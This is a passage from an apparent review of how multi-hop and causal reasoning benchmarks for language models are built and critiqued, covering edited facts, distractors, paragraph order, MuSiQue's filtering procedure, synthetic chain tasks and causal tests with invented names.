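If a model can name Radiohead's singer without reading the context, adding distractors won't show whether it used the context. Editing the facts can show this, because the correct answer then differs from the one the model learned in training. Some causal benchmarks similarly use stories that contradict common knowledge.

*CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) combined edited facts with false chains and tested models from 2025. Its questions come from MuSiQue, which lists the intermediate answers for each one. A language model replaced every intermediate and final answer with an invented name and rewrote the supporting paragraphs to match. For example, one question asks who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*. The rewritten paragraphs would name an invented distributor and an invented founder of that distributor. For a question with N hops, the language model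 also wrote N false chains, each branching off the true chain at a different hop.

| Context | Gemini 2.5 Pro, exact match | Qwen2.5-7B, exact match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original supporting paragraphs | 59.08 | 34.96 |
| Edited supporting paragraphs | 50.86 | 24.77 |
| Edited paragraphs and false chains | 47.74 | 19.30 |
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 54.86 with the original supporting paragraphs to 40.25 with edited facts and false chains, and GPT-4o's fell from 47.66 to 39.59. Yun and colleagues also report 44.27 for Gemini, apparently in the same full setting, so the false chains lowered its score by between three and seven points.

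They attribute the first drop to the difficulty of overriding memorised facts. But memory may instead have helped with the original questions. A model that misread the paragraphs could still remember one of the real founders of the film's distributor, but it could not remember an invented one. The automatic rewriting may also have introduced errors. Counting how often the models gave the original answer would help to separate these explanations, because a model that can't override its memory should give the real founder's name rather than some other wrong answer.

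The small second drop suggests that Gemini could usually reject the false chains, but it may not have needed to follow the true one, because the false chains use different relations as well as different names. If a false paragraph is about who financed a company and the question is about who founded one, a model can reject the paragraph without working out which company distributed the film. AddDoc's copies don't have this weakness because they keep the original wording.

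In *CofCA*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) edited 300 HotpotQA passages in two stages, which helps show how much of a drop in score comes from new wording. They first replaced names and other key phrases, then paraphrased the text by translating it into Chinese and back. GPT-4's exact match fell from 71.35 to 65.62 after the first stage and 63.49 after the second. OpenAI's o1-preview fell from 78.35 to 71.55 and then 68.18. For both models, about 30% of the total drop came at the second stage, which was meant to change only the wording. With 300 passages, differences of two or three points could be due to chance, although all six models tested fell at both stages. They also wrote new questions for the edited passages, so some of the drop may come from the questions.

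*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) studies cases where a model has to combine an edited fact from the context with another fact from memory. For example, the context could say that a different musician sings in Radiohead but leave out that musician's birthday. A model asked for the singer's birthday couldn't find it by matching words, because it wouldn't be in the text.

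### Reordered paragraphs

Most current language models process text from left to right, so their computation at each word can use only the text up to that point. If Yorke's biography comes first, the model processes his date of birth before the statement that he sings in Radiohead. It can still connect the two facts when it generates its answer.

Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025), in *Masking in Multi-hop QA*, arranged the supporting paragraphs of 2,417 MuSiQue questions in the order of the chain and in reverse. The contexts also included distractors. These are the accuracies of some of their models:

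| Model | Reverse order | Dataset's order | Chain order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, immediate answer | 36.9% | 36.4% | 35.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, immediate answer | 26.8% | 28.6% | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, step-by-step reasoning | 34.2% | 36.2% | 38.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on MuSiQue | 55.7% | 58.1% | 59.5% |
| Flan-T5 XL | 44.9% | 47.3% | 49.5% |

Without training on MuSiQue, the Llama and Qwen models did not do consistently better with either order. After training, all eight did best when the paragraphs followed the chain, although their training data didn't favour that order. They may have learned to use the first fact while reading the second. But chain order also puts the paragraph with the answer nearer the end of the context, and Huang and colleagues found that models' attention is generally highest on the last paragraph.

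A model that is insensitive to the order of facts may still depend on each of them. In the same study, the researchers took two-hop questions whose first fact Qwen2.5 7B didn't know and removed the first paragraph of the chain. The model's accuracy fell from 40.3% to 14.8% with step-by-step reasoning, but only from 26.0% to 20.8% with immediate answers. The model relied heavily on the first fact when it wrote out its reasoning, even though moving that fact changed its accuracy by only about two points.

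Order seems to matter much more in Yu, Kim and colleagues (2024), *Unleashing Multi-Hop Reasoning Potential in Large Language Models*. They removed all distractors, tried every order of the supporting paragraphs, and found a gap between the best and worst orders of at least 10 F1 points, and as much as 26 on questions with more hops. But they chose the best and worst orders separately for each question, using the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, so order can matter for individual questions without any one order being best overall. The gap would also tend to grow with the number of hops even if the differences were random, because a two-hop question has two possible orders and a four-hop question has 24.

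Yu and colleagues also gave models the same context more than once, so that they could read any fact after any other. This raised the F1 of Llama 3.1 8B on 2WikiMultihopQA by up to 30 points. The improvement suggests that the model could combine many of the facts but often failed to when it read the context only once.

Where the facts are in the context may matter more than how far apart they are. Huang and colleagues found that models without extra training did worse as more distractors separated the supporting paragraphs. But the last supporting paragraph was always at the end, so adding distractors also moved the others further from the end. In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026) kept both supporting paragraphs within the same third of the context. Varying the distance between them usually changed accuracy by no more than about three points, while moving both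 to another third lowered one model's accuracy by almost 15 points.

### Distraction, distrust and filtering

A model can fail these tests because it didn't find the facts, even if it could have joined them. On two-hop MuSiQue questions, Zhang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B scored 40.45% with only the two needed paragraphs and an average of 23.28% when the context also included 16 distractors. When they told models which two paragraphs to use, and both were in the last third of the context, accuracy rose by 4.8 to 11.5 points, depending on the model. The hint also makes the facts easier to join, so the models lost at most this much accuracy by overlooking the evidence.

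Distractors can also lower scores on questions that don't need a chain. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) describes tests on HotpotQA and single-hop datasets with varying shares of hard distractors. Across the datasets, the first 10% of hard distractors generally caused a disproportionate share of the total drop in scores. A few confusing paragraphs may therefore explain much of a drop that looks like a failure to chain. Bhuiya and colleagues could test for this by adding their false paragraphs to the separate one-hop questions. If accuracy fell as much on those questions, chaining would not be the problem.

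Longer reasoning doesn't always help. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that as distractors became more similar to the question, reasoning models wrote more but answered less accurately. But in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode scored at least as well with the distractors as without them.

Models may also distrust text that reads oddly. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) notes that replacing individual words produces less coherent evidence than writing a new passage. Such distrust would help a model reject Valencia Street Circuit Limited but lower its score when the right answer depends on an edited fact.

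Models may distrust invented text, but real updates reduce this problem because the new facts are true. In *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models for each fact needed to answer a question, then supplied the ones they didn't know. For a question about where the UK prime minister's spouse was born, a model with outdated knowledge might name Rishi Sunak as prime minister, and it would then be told that the prime minister is Keir Starmer. They tested several models, including o4-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and the Qwen3 family. Supplying the correct facts helped little and sometimes lowered scores. Distrust of invented text can't explain these failures, which occurred because some models didn't use the new facts and others used them but still reasoned badly.

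A model can also keep a stable score without chaining. In the hockey example, it could resist the false chain by discarding every paragraph that mentions playoffs and returning the only capacity left, without using the name of the home arena. A stricter test would keep both capacities in the context and swap the arenas' names in the two paragraphs about the team, so that Maple Leaf Arena hosted the home games. A model that chains should then change its answer from 3,677 to 4,500.

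## Datasets built so that every step is needed

Deleting or changing facts can expose shortcuts in a finished dataset. Builders can also try to prevent shortcuts when they put the questions together, as Trivedi and colleagues did with MuSiQue.

Dataset builders try to make every step necessary because they calculate that a model that takes only the last step, with success rate r, can outscore one that takes all k steps and succeeds at most p^k of the time, where p is its success rate per step. With p = 0.9 and r = 0.7, chaining scores higher at three hops (0.73) but lower at four (0.66). Builders have little control over p, which depends mostly on the model, but they can lower r by choosing the question and context carefully. For chaining to score higher on four-hop questions, r has to be below 0.66 if p = 0.9, and below 0.41 if p = 0.8. Weaker models gain more from skipping steps, so a dataset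 has to be stricter to make them chain.

### The MuSiQue condition

Trivedi and colleagues turned this goal into a test that a program can run on each question. Let q₁, q₂ and so on be the steps of a question, a₁, a₂ and so on their answers, C the context, and M a strong trained model. The question meets the MuSiQue condition if both of these hold:

- for every step qᵢ that uses the answer aⱼ of an earlier step, M(qᵢ with aⱼ masked, C) ≠ aᵢ
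- for every step qᵢ, M(qᵢ, no context) ≠ aᵢ

The Radiohead question has the steps "Who is the singer of Radiohead?" and "When was Thom Yorke born?" Masking the name in the second step leaves "When was ___ born?" If the context has only one birth date, M will find it without the name, and the question fails the first requirement. If M can answer either step from memory, the question fails the second. The first requirement lowers r, and the second makes the model read the text.

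### Composing questions from single hops

HotpotQA's workers looked at two linked paragraphs and thought up a question. Trivedi and colleagues worked in the other direction, starting with single-hop questions:

1. They took questions and their paragraphs from five datasets based on Wikipedia, and dropped any question that none of five trained models could answer even partly, since it probably contained an error.
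2. A program looked for pairs in which the second question mentions the answer to the first. "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" combine into "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"
3. The program dropped pairs that failed a simplified version of the condition. It kept a first question if two models usually failed it without its paragraph. It kept a second question if they had trouble with the masked version, given the needed paragraph and nine others. Only 26.5% of the second questions survived.
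4. It joined the surviving pairs into chains and branching graphs with two to four steps.
5. It divided the questions so that the training set shares no single-hop question, answer or supporting paragraph with the development and test sets.
6. It gave each question 20 paragraphs. The distractors are supporting paragraphs of other single-hop questions.
7. Seventeen crowd workers wrote each graph out as one question. They also checked that the linking names referred to the same thing, and rejected about 8% of the pairs.
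8. The program gave each question an unanswerable twin, with the same wording but a context that lacks the answer to one step.

The result is 24,814 answerable questions, of which 16,899 have two hops, 5,910 have three and 2,005 have four.

To find out which steps mattered, the team rebuilt the dataset without some of them and trained new models on each version. The figures are answer F1:

| Version | Reads one paragraph | Never sees the question | Reads everything |
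| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full procedure | 32.0 | 3.4 | 42.3 |
| No filter for masked or remembered answers (step 3) | 59.2 | 8.6 | 60.6 |
| Random division into training and test sets (step 5) | 85.1 | 69.5 | 87.3 |

The split between training and test data had the largest effect. When the same single-hop questions appear in both, a model can memorise their answers and then do well even without seeing the question.

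The source of the distractors also mattered. When they came from all of Wikipedia, a model that never saw the question could still identify the supporting paragraphs with an F1 of 66.4, so those paragraphs must have looked different from the distractors. When the distractors were supporting paragraphs from other questions, its F1 fell to 0.

### Scores in 2021 and 2026

The best of the original models scored 49.8 F1 on MuSiQue's development set, 28 points below the human score of 78.0.

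Current models have closed most of that gap. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave 790 MuSiQue questions to DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max, which answered 86% to 89% correctly. Accuracy and F1 are different measures, so these results don't prove that the models beat people.

Scores may have little room to rise above 89%. Tao and colleagues rejected seven questions in a sample of 80 as defective. For one question about which team a prize-winning footballer plays for, the only accepted answer is the Egyptian national team, but models name the player's club. They inspected only questions that at most two of nine models answered correctly, so others may also be defective.

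Scores also depend heavily on the set-up. In *Track, Rank, Crack*, Liu (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an agent that had to search the 20 paragraphs and saw three per search. It got about 52% of the development questions right, scored by exact match.

### A filter is only as strong as its model

The MuSiQue condition refers to a particular model M, which in step 3 was Longformer, a language model from 2020. A question that Longformer couldn't answer with the name masked may be easy for a better model, so the filter guarantees nothing about later models.

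The guarantee was already incomplete in 2021. When Trivedi and colleagues trained Longformer on the finished training set and ran the filter again on the development set, 79.0% of the second questions passed. The model could answer the other 21% without the earlier answer, although it differed from the original filter's model only in having more suitable training.

Tao and colleagues measured the effect on current models by removing one needed piece of evidence at a time. The figures are averages over their three models. The last column counts only questions that a model first answered correctly:

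| Dataset | Accuracy with everything | Accuracy with one piece removed | Removals that made a right answer wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 81.2% | 69.7% | 16.6% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 88.6% | 74.5% | 17.0% |
| MuSiQue | 87.4% | 65.4% | 27.4% |

Removing a similar amount of irrelevant text barely changed the scores. MuSiQue does better than the two other datasets, but its questions can still be answered after almost three-quarters of the removals. The 65.4% is a rough stand-in for r and is about twice the one-paragraph model's score in 2021.

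A model may still answer correctly after a fact is removed, either because it has memorized the fact or because it can guess the answer from the remaining text. To rule out both, Tao and colleagues replaced the people, places and works in the questions with invented ones, split some facts into two sentences that a reader has to combine, and added complete chains of facts that lead to wrong answers. In their example, the question is which museum displays a manuscript by Evan Hale's son. The son wrote *Winter Letters*, which is at the Harbor Museum. The text also mentions a nephew who wrote *Cedar Pages*, which is at the West Museum, so a model cannot find the answer just by looking for a museum.

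They tested the changes separately on the 73 sound questions from their sample:

| Version | Accuracy | Removals that made a right answer wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 94.9% | 23.3% |
| Invented names, no rival chains | 93.0% | 57.9% |
| Invented names and rival chains | 82.8% | 91.3% |

The new names and split facts account for about half of the improvement. With those changes, models still found the right answer after 42% of the removals. They couldn't have remembered it, so they were probably returning the only thing in the text that fitted the end of the question. Adding rival chains mostly prevented this.

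This approach has an advantage over MuSiQue's filter because it doesn't select questions by whether some model fails them. The text contains a rival answer however strong the model is. The approach also makes the questions much harder for older models. GPT-4o fell from 62.6% to 17.8% on the questions it attempted in both forms, while the three current models scored between 68.5% and 83.5% on the full rebuilt set. About two-thirds of the current models' errors were the exact answer of a rival chain, so when these models erred, they had usually completed a chain but picked the wrong one.

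### Templates and an added calculation

2WikiMultiHopQA also joins single facts, but takes them from Wikidata, according to *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* (2026). Wikidata is a database that stores facts as triples, such as (Louis XIV, father, Louis XIII). *ConRAG* (2026) explains that two triples form a chain if the second starts with the entity that ends the first (the bridge entity), the first entity's article mentions the bridge entity, and the bridge entity's article mentions the answer. Adding (Louis XIII, date of birth, 27 September 1601) to the triple above gives a question about the birth date of Louis XIV's father.

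A limited set of hand-written rules then turns triples into questions. This takes little work, and the training set has about 167,000 questions, compared with MuSiQue's 20,000. But the questions are so alike that a model can often infer the question from the paragraphs. This is probably why a model that never saw the question still got half of the answers right. It also picked out the supporting paragraphs with an F1 of 92.0. In 2021, a Longformer trained on the whole dataset reached an answer F1 of 87.7, above the human score of 83.2.

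*MoreHopQA* (Schnitzler, Ho and colleagues, 2024) adds a step to the end of existing questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. For example, one question asks for the date three weeks after the birth of Louis XIV's father (18 October 1601) instead of the birth date itself. Others ask for details such as the last letter of a person's first name. The team wrote 97 templates for these steps, and people checked and corrected the 1,118 questions in the main version. On a sample of questions, people averaged 84.3% by exact match. The models the team tested, including GPT-4, did well on the original questions but struggled with the extended ones.

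The added step makes copying useless, since the answer isn't in the text, and probably also defeats memory, because few documents mention what happened three weeks after Louis XIII's birth. However, it does nothing to make the earlier steps necessary. Suppose a model does the final calculation correctly with probability c. Then:

success by chaining = p² × c

success by guessing the date = r × c

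The calculation in MoreHopQA lowers the success rates of following the chain and of taking a shortcut by the same factor, so it can't change which strategy is better. A model that finds a birth date without working out whose it is can add three weeks to it as easily as a model that followed the chain. A lower score on MoreHopQA may therefore reflect poor calendar arithmetic rather than skipped hops.

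### Questions that give away the path

The questions in all of these datasets show the model which steps to take. Once a question mentions the father of Louis XIV, the first thing to look up is obvious. *Demystifying Deep Search* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this path-hinting and gives the example of a question asking for the husband of the stepmother of the Australian footballer Kane Cornes's brother. Other search benchmarks, such as BrowseComp, instead list distinctive attributes of the target: a radio presenter and former footballer, at least 20 years older than his wife, who was a candidate for parliament in 2007. The model then looks for someone who fits the description and may not need a chain.

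Their own benchmark, WebDetective, would simply ask who Kane Cornes's father is. On the ordinary web, this is a one-hop question. The researchers make it longer by changing what the model can find:

1. They start with a question about one Wikipedia page whose answer is another page, and remove the direct link between the two.
2. A program finds the shortest remaining route through Wikipedia's links. Here it goes from Kane to his brother Chad, to Chad's stepmother Nicole and to Nicole's husband Graham.
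3. They mask the names so that the model can discover each page only by visiting the one before it.
4. They keep the question if the language model Qwen3-235B can't answer it from memory, can answer it with the whole chain, and can't answer it when any one link is missing.
5. People check the questions that remain. The final set has 200.

The best of 25 models, OpenAI's o3-Pro, answered 56.0% of the questions correctly, and GPT-5 and Grok-4 each answered 50.5%. These models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

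WebDetective comes closer than MuSiQue to Nwadike and colleagues' strict definition of reasoning, which requires a model to choose the next step as well as carry it out. But step 4 has the same weakness as MuSiQue's filter, because its checks show only that Qwen3-235B needed every link. A model with more knowledge of Australian football may not need them all.

Song and colleagues also report that GPT-5 had gathered or already knew all the necessary facts for 79% of the questions, far more than it answered correctly. They conclude that combining facts is a greater problem than finding them. That may overstate the problem of combining facts, because they sometimes tested whether a model knew a missing fact by asking for it directly, for example by asking who Kane Cornes's brother is. The question reveals that the brother matters, which the model was supposed to discover itself.

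### Does accuracy fall as p^k?

If a model takes every step, its accuracy should fall as chains get longer. If it takes only the last step, its accuracy should stay about the same. MuSiQue provides a way to compare these patterns. In this table, the predicted rows take the value of p implied by the system's two-hop score and apply it to longer chains:

| System | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
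| Step-by-step model from 2021 (F1) | 57.9 | 47.9 | 28.1 |
| Predicted by p^k | 57.9 | 44.1 | 33.5 |
| Whole-context model from 2021 (F1) | about 42 | about 42 | about 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a search agent (exact match) | 54.6 | 52.0 | 42.0 |
| Predicted by p^k | 54.6 | 40.3 | 29.8 |

The step-by-step model splits each question into single hops and answers them in order. Its scores fall roughly as predicted. The whole-context model reads everything at once and does equally well at every length, as expected if it mostly guesses the last step. Claude's accuracy falls, but more slowly than p^k.

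You, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Chinese Commonsense Reasoning with a Multi-hop Reasoning Perspective*, provide a more direct check because they measured the accuracy of single steps. Their questions come without any text, so models have to recall the facts. One asks when a Russian scientist died who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in the year Vladimir Putin first became president. The researchers asked each model the whole question and also each step separately, with the correct earlier answer filled in:

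| Model | One step (3-hop) | Predicted p³ | Whole question | One step (6-hop) | Predicted p⁶ | Whole question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.9% | 63.4% | 75.9% | 86.9% | 43.0% | 66.9% |
| OpenAI o1 | 80.0% | 51.1% | 71.0% | 83.5% | 33.8% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1% | 61.7% | 73.4% | 87.5% | 44.8% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.4% | 37.9% | 48.2% | 76.6% | 20.2% | 54.3% |
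| Baichuan4-Turbo | 80.5% | 52.1% | 43.3% | 80.6% | 27.3% | 26.5% |

Most models scored above the prediction, by a wide margin on six-hop questions. Baichuan4-Turbo was close to the prediction at six hops and below it at three. o1 and GPT-4.1 did slightly better on six hops than on three, but with only 166 six-hop questions, small differences mean little.

Accuracy above p^k could mean that the models used shortcuts. A model that can recall when one Russian Nobel laureate died might give that date without working out when Putin took office. But a model that carries out every step can also beat p^k, because the formula assumes that errors are independent, and a model that has learned one fact about a subject has probably learned others. Suppose that a model never makes a mistake on three-quarters of the questions and gets each step right with probability 0.6 on the rest. Its average step accuracy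 is 0.9, so the formula predicts 0.9⁴ = 0.66 on four-hop questions, but its actual accuracy is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6⁴ = 0.78. Any such variation between questions raises multi-hop accuracy above the prediction, because the average of p^k is higher than the k-th power of the average p when p varies.

Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, derived limits that don't assume independence. If εᵢ is the probability of an error at step i, then

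largest εᵢ ≤ error of the whole chain ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ

The left side also requires that a later mistake can't cancel out an earlier one. A model that chains four steps, each with 90% accuracy, could score anywhere between 60% and 90%. For DeepSeek-R1 on six hops, the range is 21% to 87%. Almost any realistic accuracy curve fits within these limits, so how fast accuracy falls is weak evidence about whether a model chains.

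Steps can also differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to inference, such as where the evidence appears in the context. Zhang and colleagues found that Ministral-8B answered 29.7% of two-hop MuSiQue questions when both needed paragraphs were at the start of the context, 18.7% when both were in the middle, and 21.5% with one in each place. If the steps were independent, the expected score with one in each place would be √(0.297 × 0.187) = 23.6%. The actual score was slightly lower, so the paragraph that was harder to notice reduced the score more than independence would predict.

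Questions with more hops may also be more ambiguous. *MARCH* (2025) used several language models to sort MuSiQue's training questions into ambiguous and unambiguous ones. In samples of 1,000 from each group, the ambiguous questions averaged 2.44 hops and the others 2.07. The items that Tao and colleagues rejected include a four-hop question that they couldn't interpret as a single question. It refers to the Ajuran Empire, Thailand and the home country of someone or something called Vat Yotkeo. Wording like this may partly explain a drop in accuracy at four hops. Liu's agent also ran out of turns before answering 17.8% of the four-hop questions.

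### Synthetic chains

Artificial tasks avoid some of these problems because a program can set the number of hops and the length of the text separately. Four are in common use:

- Variable tracking, from the benchmark RULER, hides assignments such as "X = 4721", "Y = X" and "Z = Y" in filler text and asks which variables have the value 4721. Each further assignment adds a hop.
- BABILong scatters short statements about people and objects through the text of books. To find an apple, a model may need one sentence about who picked it up and another about where that person went.
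- NoLiMa avoids shared words between the question and the sentence that answers it. The text might mention that someone lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might ask who has been to Dresden. The model has to supply the link from memory.
- GraphWalks, from OpenAI, fills the prompt with connections between random codes and asks which codes a search reaches after a given number of steps.

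Models can't answer from memory because the values and codes are random, and every step is of the same kind, so p should vary less than it does on MuSiQue. The builder can also calculate r. For example, if variable tracking asked for the starting value of one variable and the text contained five chains of the same form, a guess would be right one time in five.

Tasks designed to require every step omit much of what makes ordinary questions hard. In variable tracking, the only relation is "equals", so a model never has to tell a son from a nephew or decide which fact matters. It can repeat one matching routine until the chain ends. In BABILong, a plain sentence about an apple may stand out from the prose of a novel, which makes the evidence easier to find. Tao and colleagues point out that a model may not need every link in a long chain.

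Performance on one set of chains may not carry over to others, even within an artificial task. Shin and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B on 119 single text-processing commands for the Bash command line, such as sorting lines or keeping the first five, and then on chains of two to four commands that left out 30 of the 119. On new chains of two to six commands, the model scored 88% when every command had appeared in the training chains, 73% when one had not, and 46% when none had. It had practised every command separately throughout training, so p^k would predict much smaller differences. The model seems to have learned to chain particular commands more than to chain commands in general.

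Tao and colleagues tried to combine artificial chains with realistic text. They invented 216 chains of facts, each with rival chains, and spread the sentences through documents of roughly 11,000 to 575,000 tokens. Claude Opus 5 averaged 82.6% over three runs, GPT-5.6 Sol 64.5%, and the lowest-scoring of the 16 models 26.1%. When they removed needed evidence in tests of three models, right answers became wrong at least 96% of the time.

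Those three models scored between 26% and 41% on the long documents, compared with 68.5% to 83.5% on the rebuilt MuSiQue questions. The two sets differ in text length and in the questions themselves, so the gap could come from trouble finding the facts or joining them. Telling these causes apart would require testing the same chains in short and long documents and varying the number of hops separately.

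## Causal tests whose answers cannot be recalled

Because people write so much about everyday causes and effects, a model can often answer questions like e-CARE's by association. Researchers building newer causal tests therefore look for questions that a model can't answer by recalling what usually causes what.

### The dispute over familiar links

Researchers disagree about what a good score on familiar causal questions means. In 2023, Kıcıman and colleagues reported that language models did well on causal tasks. That same year, Zečević and colleagues argued that the models may be "causal parrots", which repeat causal statements from their training text without inferring anything.

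A model can score high on familiar causal links either by recalling them or by reasoning from the supplied text. On unfamiliar links, a model that relies on recall should fail, while one that reasons from the text should do about as well as before. A lower score on unfamiliar links isn't proof of recall, because the new questions may be harder for other reasons.

*Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey by Yang and colleagues that found serious design flaws in most causal benchmarks, including unsuitable scoring and test data that models may have seen in training. A better benchmark would need unseen questions and a score that helps explain why a model went wrong.

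### Fresh news and invented words

Chi and colleagues built CausalProbe-2024 from news articles too recent to be in the training data of the models they tested, and concluded that models mostly rely on correlations. But a dataset like this no longer tests models on unseen material once companies train new ones on that year's news.

In *CausalityCheck*, Li, Duo and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent models from recalling answers by replacing a name in each story with an invented one. In one story, growing interest in artificial intelligence has led to more media coverage, and critics accuse journalists of adding to the hype. The question is what the interest has meant for media coverage, and the answer is that the media have a greater responsibility to report accurately. The altered version replaces "artificial intelligence (AI)" with "synthetica cognita (SC)".

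They turned each question into four tasks, which gave 8,920 items, and tested 18 models. The table shows the accuracy of three of them with the real name and then with the invented word:

| Task | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer the question | 100% → 100% | 100% → 99% | 100% → 98% |
| Judge whether the text is sufficient to answer it | 86% → 79% | 87% → 84% | 85% → 76% |
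| Judge whether a causal chain is correct | 48% → 93% | 60% → 54% | 50% → 49% |
| Grade a conclusion as one of four types | 44% → 52% | 36% → 60% | 29% → 48% |

Nearly all the models had a higher average score across the four tasks with invented words than with real names. Li, Duo and colleagues conclude that real names lead models to rely on what they learned in training, while invented words make them reason from the text. The scores on the individual tasks don't support this well. A model that recalled its answers should do worse without the real name, but accuracy on the questions themselves hardly changed. The gains came from the judging and grading tasks, and human annotators agreed least on the grading labels.

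Claude's 45-point jump in judging chains is also hard to explain. Based on the story about AI, the researchers suggest that Claude avoids negative conclusions about AI but not about "SC". That can't explain a jump this large across news stories on many subjects.

Most of the 18 models scored close to 50% on judging chains, about what they would get by guessing. Li, Duo and colleagues take this as evidence that models reach right answers through wrong chains. However, one of the chains they label incorrect runs from interest in AI to more coverage, more articles and a better understanding of AI. This chain is plausible but doesn't lead to the answer in question, so a model that called it correct may have misunderstood the task.

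The near-perfect scores on the questions themselves are ambiguous too. The researchers attribute them to models having seen the news stories in training, but the text also contains the information needed to answer. Replacing one name doesn't hide a well-known story, so the experiment can't show whether models recalled the answers or worked them out from the text. The questions may also be unusually easy, because annotators rejected between half and 71% of the generated items of this type, often for having debatable answers.

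### Stories that contradict common knowledge

*LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding* (Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tests GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B on stories written so that a shortcut gives the wrong answer. These models all date from 2024 and don't reason at length before answering unless prompted to.

Some stories mention effects before their causes. One says that a wine tasting made a charity fundraiser possible, and then that an art exhibition had led to the wine tasting. GPT-4o did well when stories followed the causal order and much worse when they reversed it, especially with longer chains. Three graduate students recovered the right order in over 98% of a sample of 150 stories, so the text was clear enough. Both versions used the same kind of chains, so the drop in performance is good evidence that GPT-4o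 often took the event mentioned first as the cause.

Other stories contradict what a model would expect. In one, a stressful job costs a woman sleep, and the lack of sleep makes her unusually cheerful. According to the story, the job led to her happiness. The researchers also built stories of three to nine events from CauseNet, a database of causal claims found on the web. They compared 100 stories containing a cause and effect that the model considered atypical with 100 that had no such conflict:

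| Story | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Causal graph first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written by a model, no conflict | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Written by a model, conflict | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
| Sentences from the web, no conflict | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Sentences from the web, conflict | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

For the last column, the model listed every causal link in the story, and a program then followed the links from one event to the other. Yamin and colleagues suggest that listing all the links makes the model reason over the whole story. A simpler explanation is that the program did the chaining and the model only had to read each link correctly, which the high scores show it usually did. When the researchers gave GPT-4o both the story and its own list of links, the improvement on reversed stories disappeared.

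The low scores on conflicting stories may partly reflect the answer key, which counts one event as a cause of another whenever a path of links connects them. In one sample story, tired workers have accidents in mines and factories, and "these accidents" are the leading cause of injury for people aged 1 to 34, which is obviously a claim about other accidents. This is the scene drift that Xiong and colleagues described, and a careful reader might refuse to join the links.

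One chain runs from streambank erosion to higher prices. If GPT-4o denies that erosion raises prices, it may be ignoring the story or judging that the links don't add up to a cause. Asking people the same questions would help distinguish these explanations. Choosing pairs that the model finds atypical may also select for chains like this one. The comparison of forward and reversed stories is stronger evidence of a shortcut, because doubts about whether the links add up to a cause apply equally to both.

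### Forks, colliders and imagined changes

In a chain where A causes C through B, A and C also tend to occur together, so a model that treats association as causation gets the right answer. A fork, in which one cause has several effects, can expose the mistake. If heavy rain causes both a power cut and flooded streets, the power cut and the floods tend to occur together, but neither causes the other. In a collider, several causes lead to one effect, as when the power cut and the floods both contribute to a traffic jam. Yamin and colleagues found that GPT-4o did somewhat worse on stories with forks and colliders than on simple chains, but the gap was much smaller than for reversed or conflicting stories.

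For *MDC-Bench*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek to extract causal structures from the introductions of research papers in seven subject groups and to write 8,422 questions about them. Models received brief background that left out the main causal chain. They had to choose the most strongly supported causal option in the basic mode and the best two in the hard mode. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking did best, scoring 84.6% in the basic mode and 59.3% in the hard mode. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model from 2024, scored 81.4% and 38.2%.

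Wang and colleagues conclude from the hard mode that models don't fully understand deep causal relationships. But DeepSeek also wrote the incorrect options and ranked them by probability. To succeed in the hard mode, a model has to agree with DeepSeek about which incorrect option is most likely, and a model can understand the main chain and still disagree.

Models did better on chains than on forks and colliders, and better on chains of up to four events than on longer ones. Wang and colleagues attribute the first difference to training data that consists mostly of chains. Confirming that would require training models on different mixtures of structures.

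Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *METER*, asked three kinds of question about each of 4,145 texts. In their example, a blocked artery has damaged a patient's heart:

- Causal discovery asks what caused the reduced blood flow.
- Intervention asks what would happen if doctors performed a procedure to open the artery.
- Counterfactual reasoning asks whether the damage would have been smaller if doctors had found the blockage at the first screening.

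To keep models from answering by recall, they first showed candidate cause–effect pairs to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B without the text. They kept a pair only if all three models said that it had no inherent causal link. Each question has five options, so guessing would score 20%:

| Model, without examples in the prompt | Discovery | Intervention | Counterfactual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
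| Qwen3-4B | 87.0% | 53.5% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.3% | 71.5% | 61.1% |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 78.0% | 67.4% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
| People | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |

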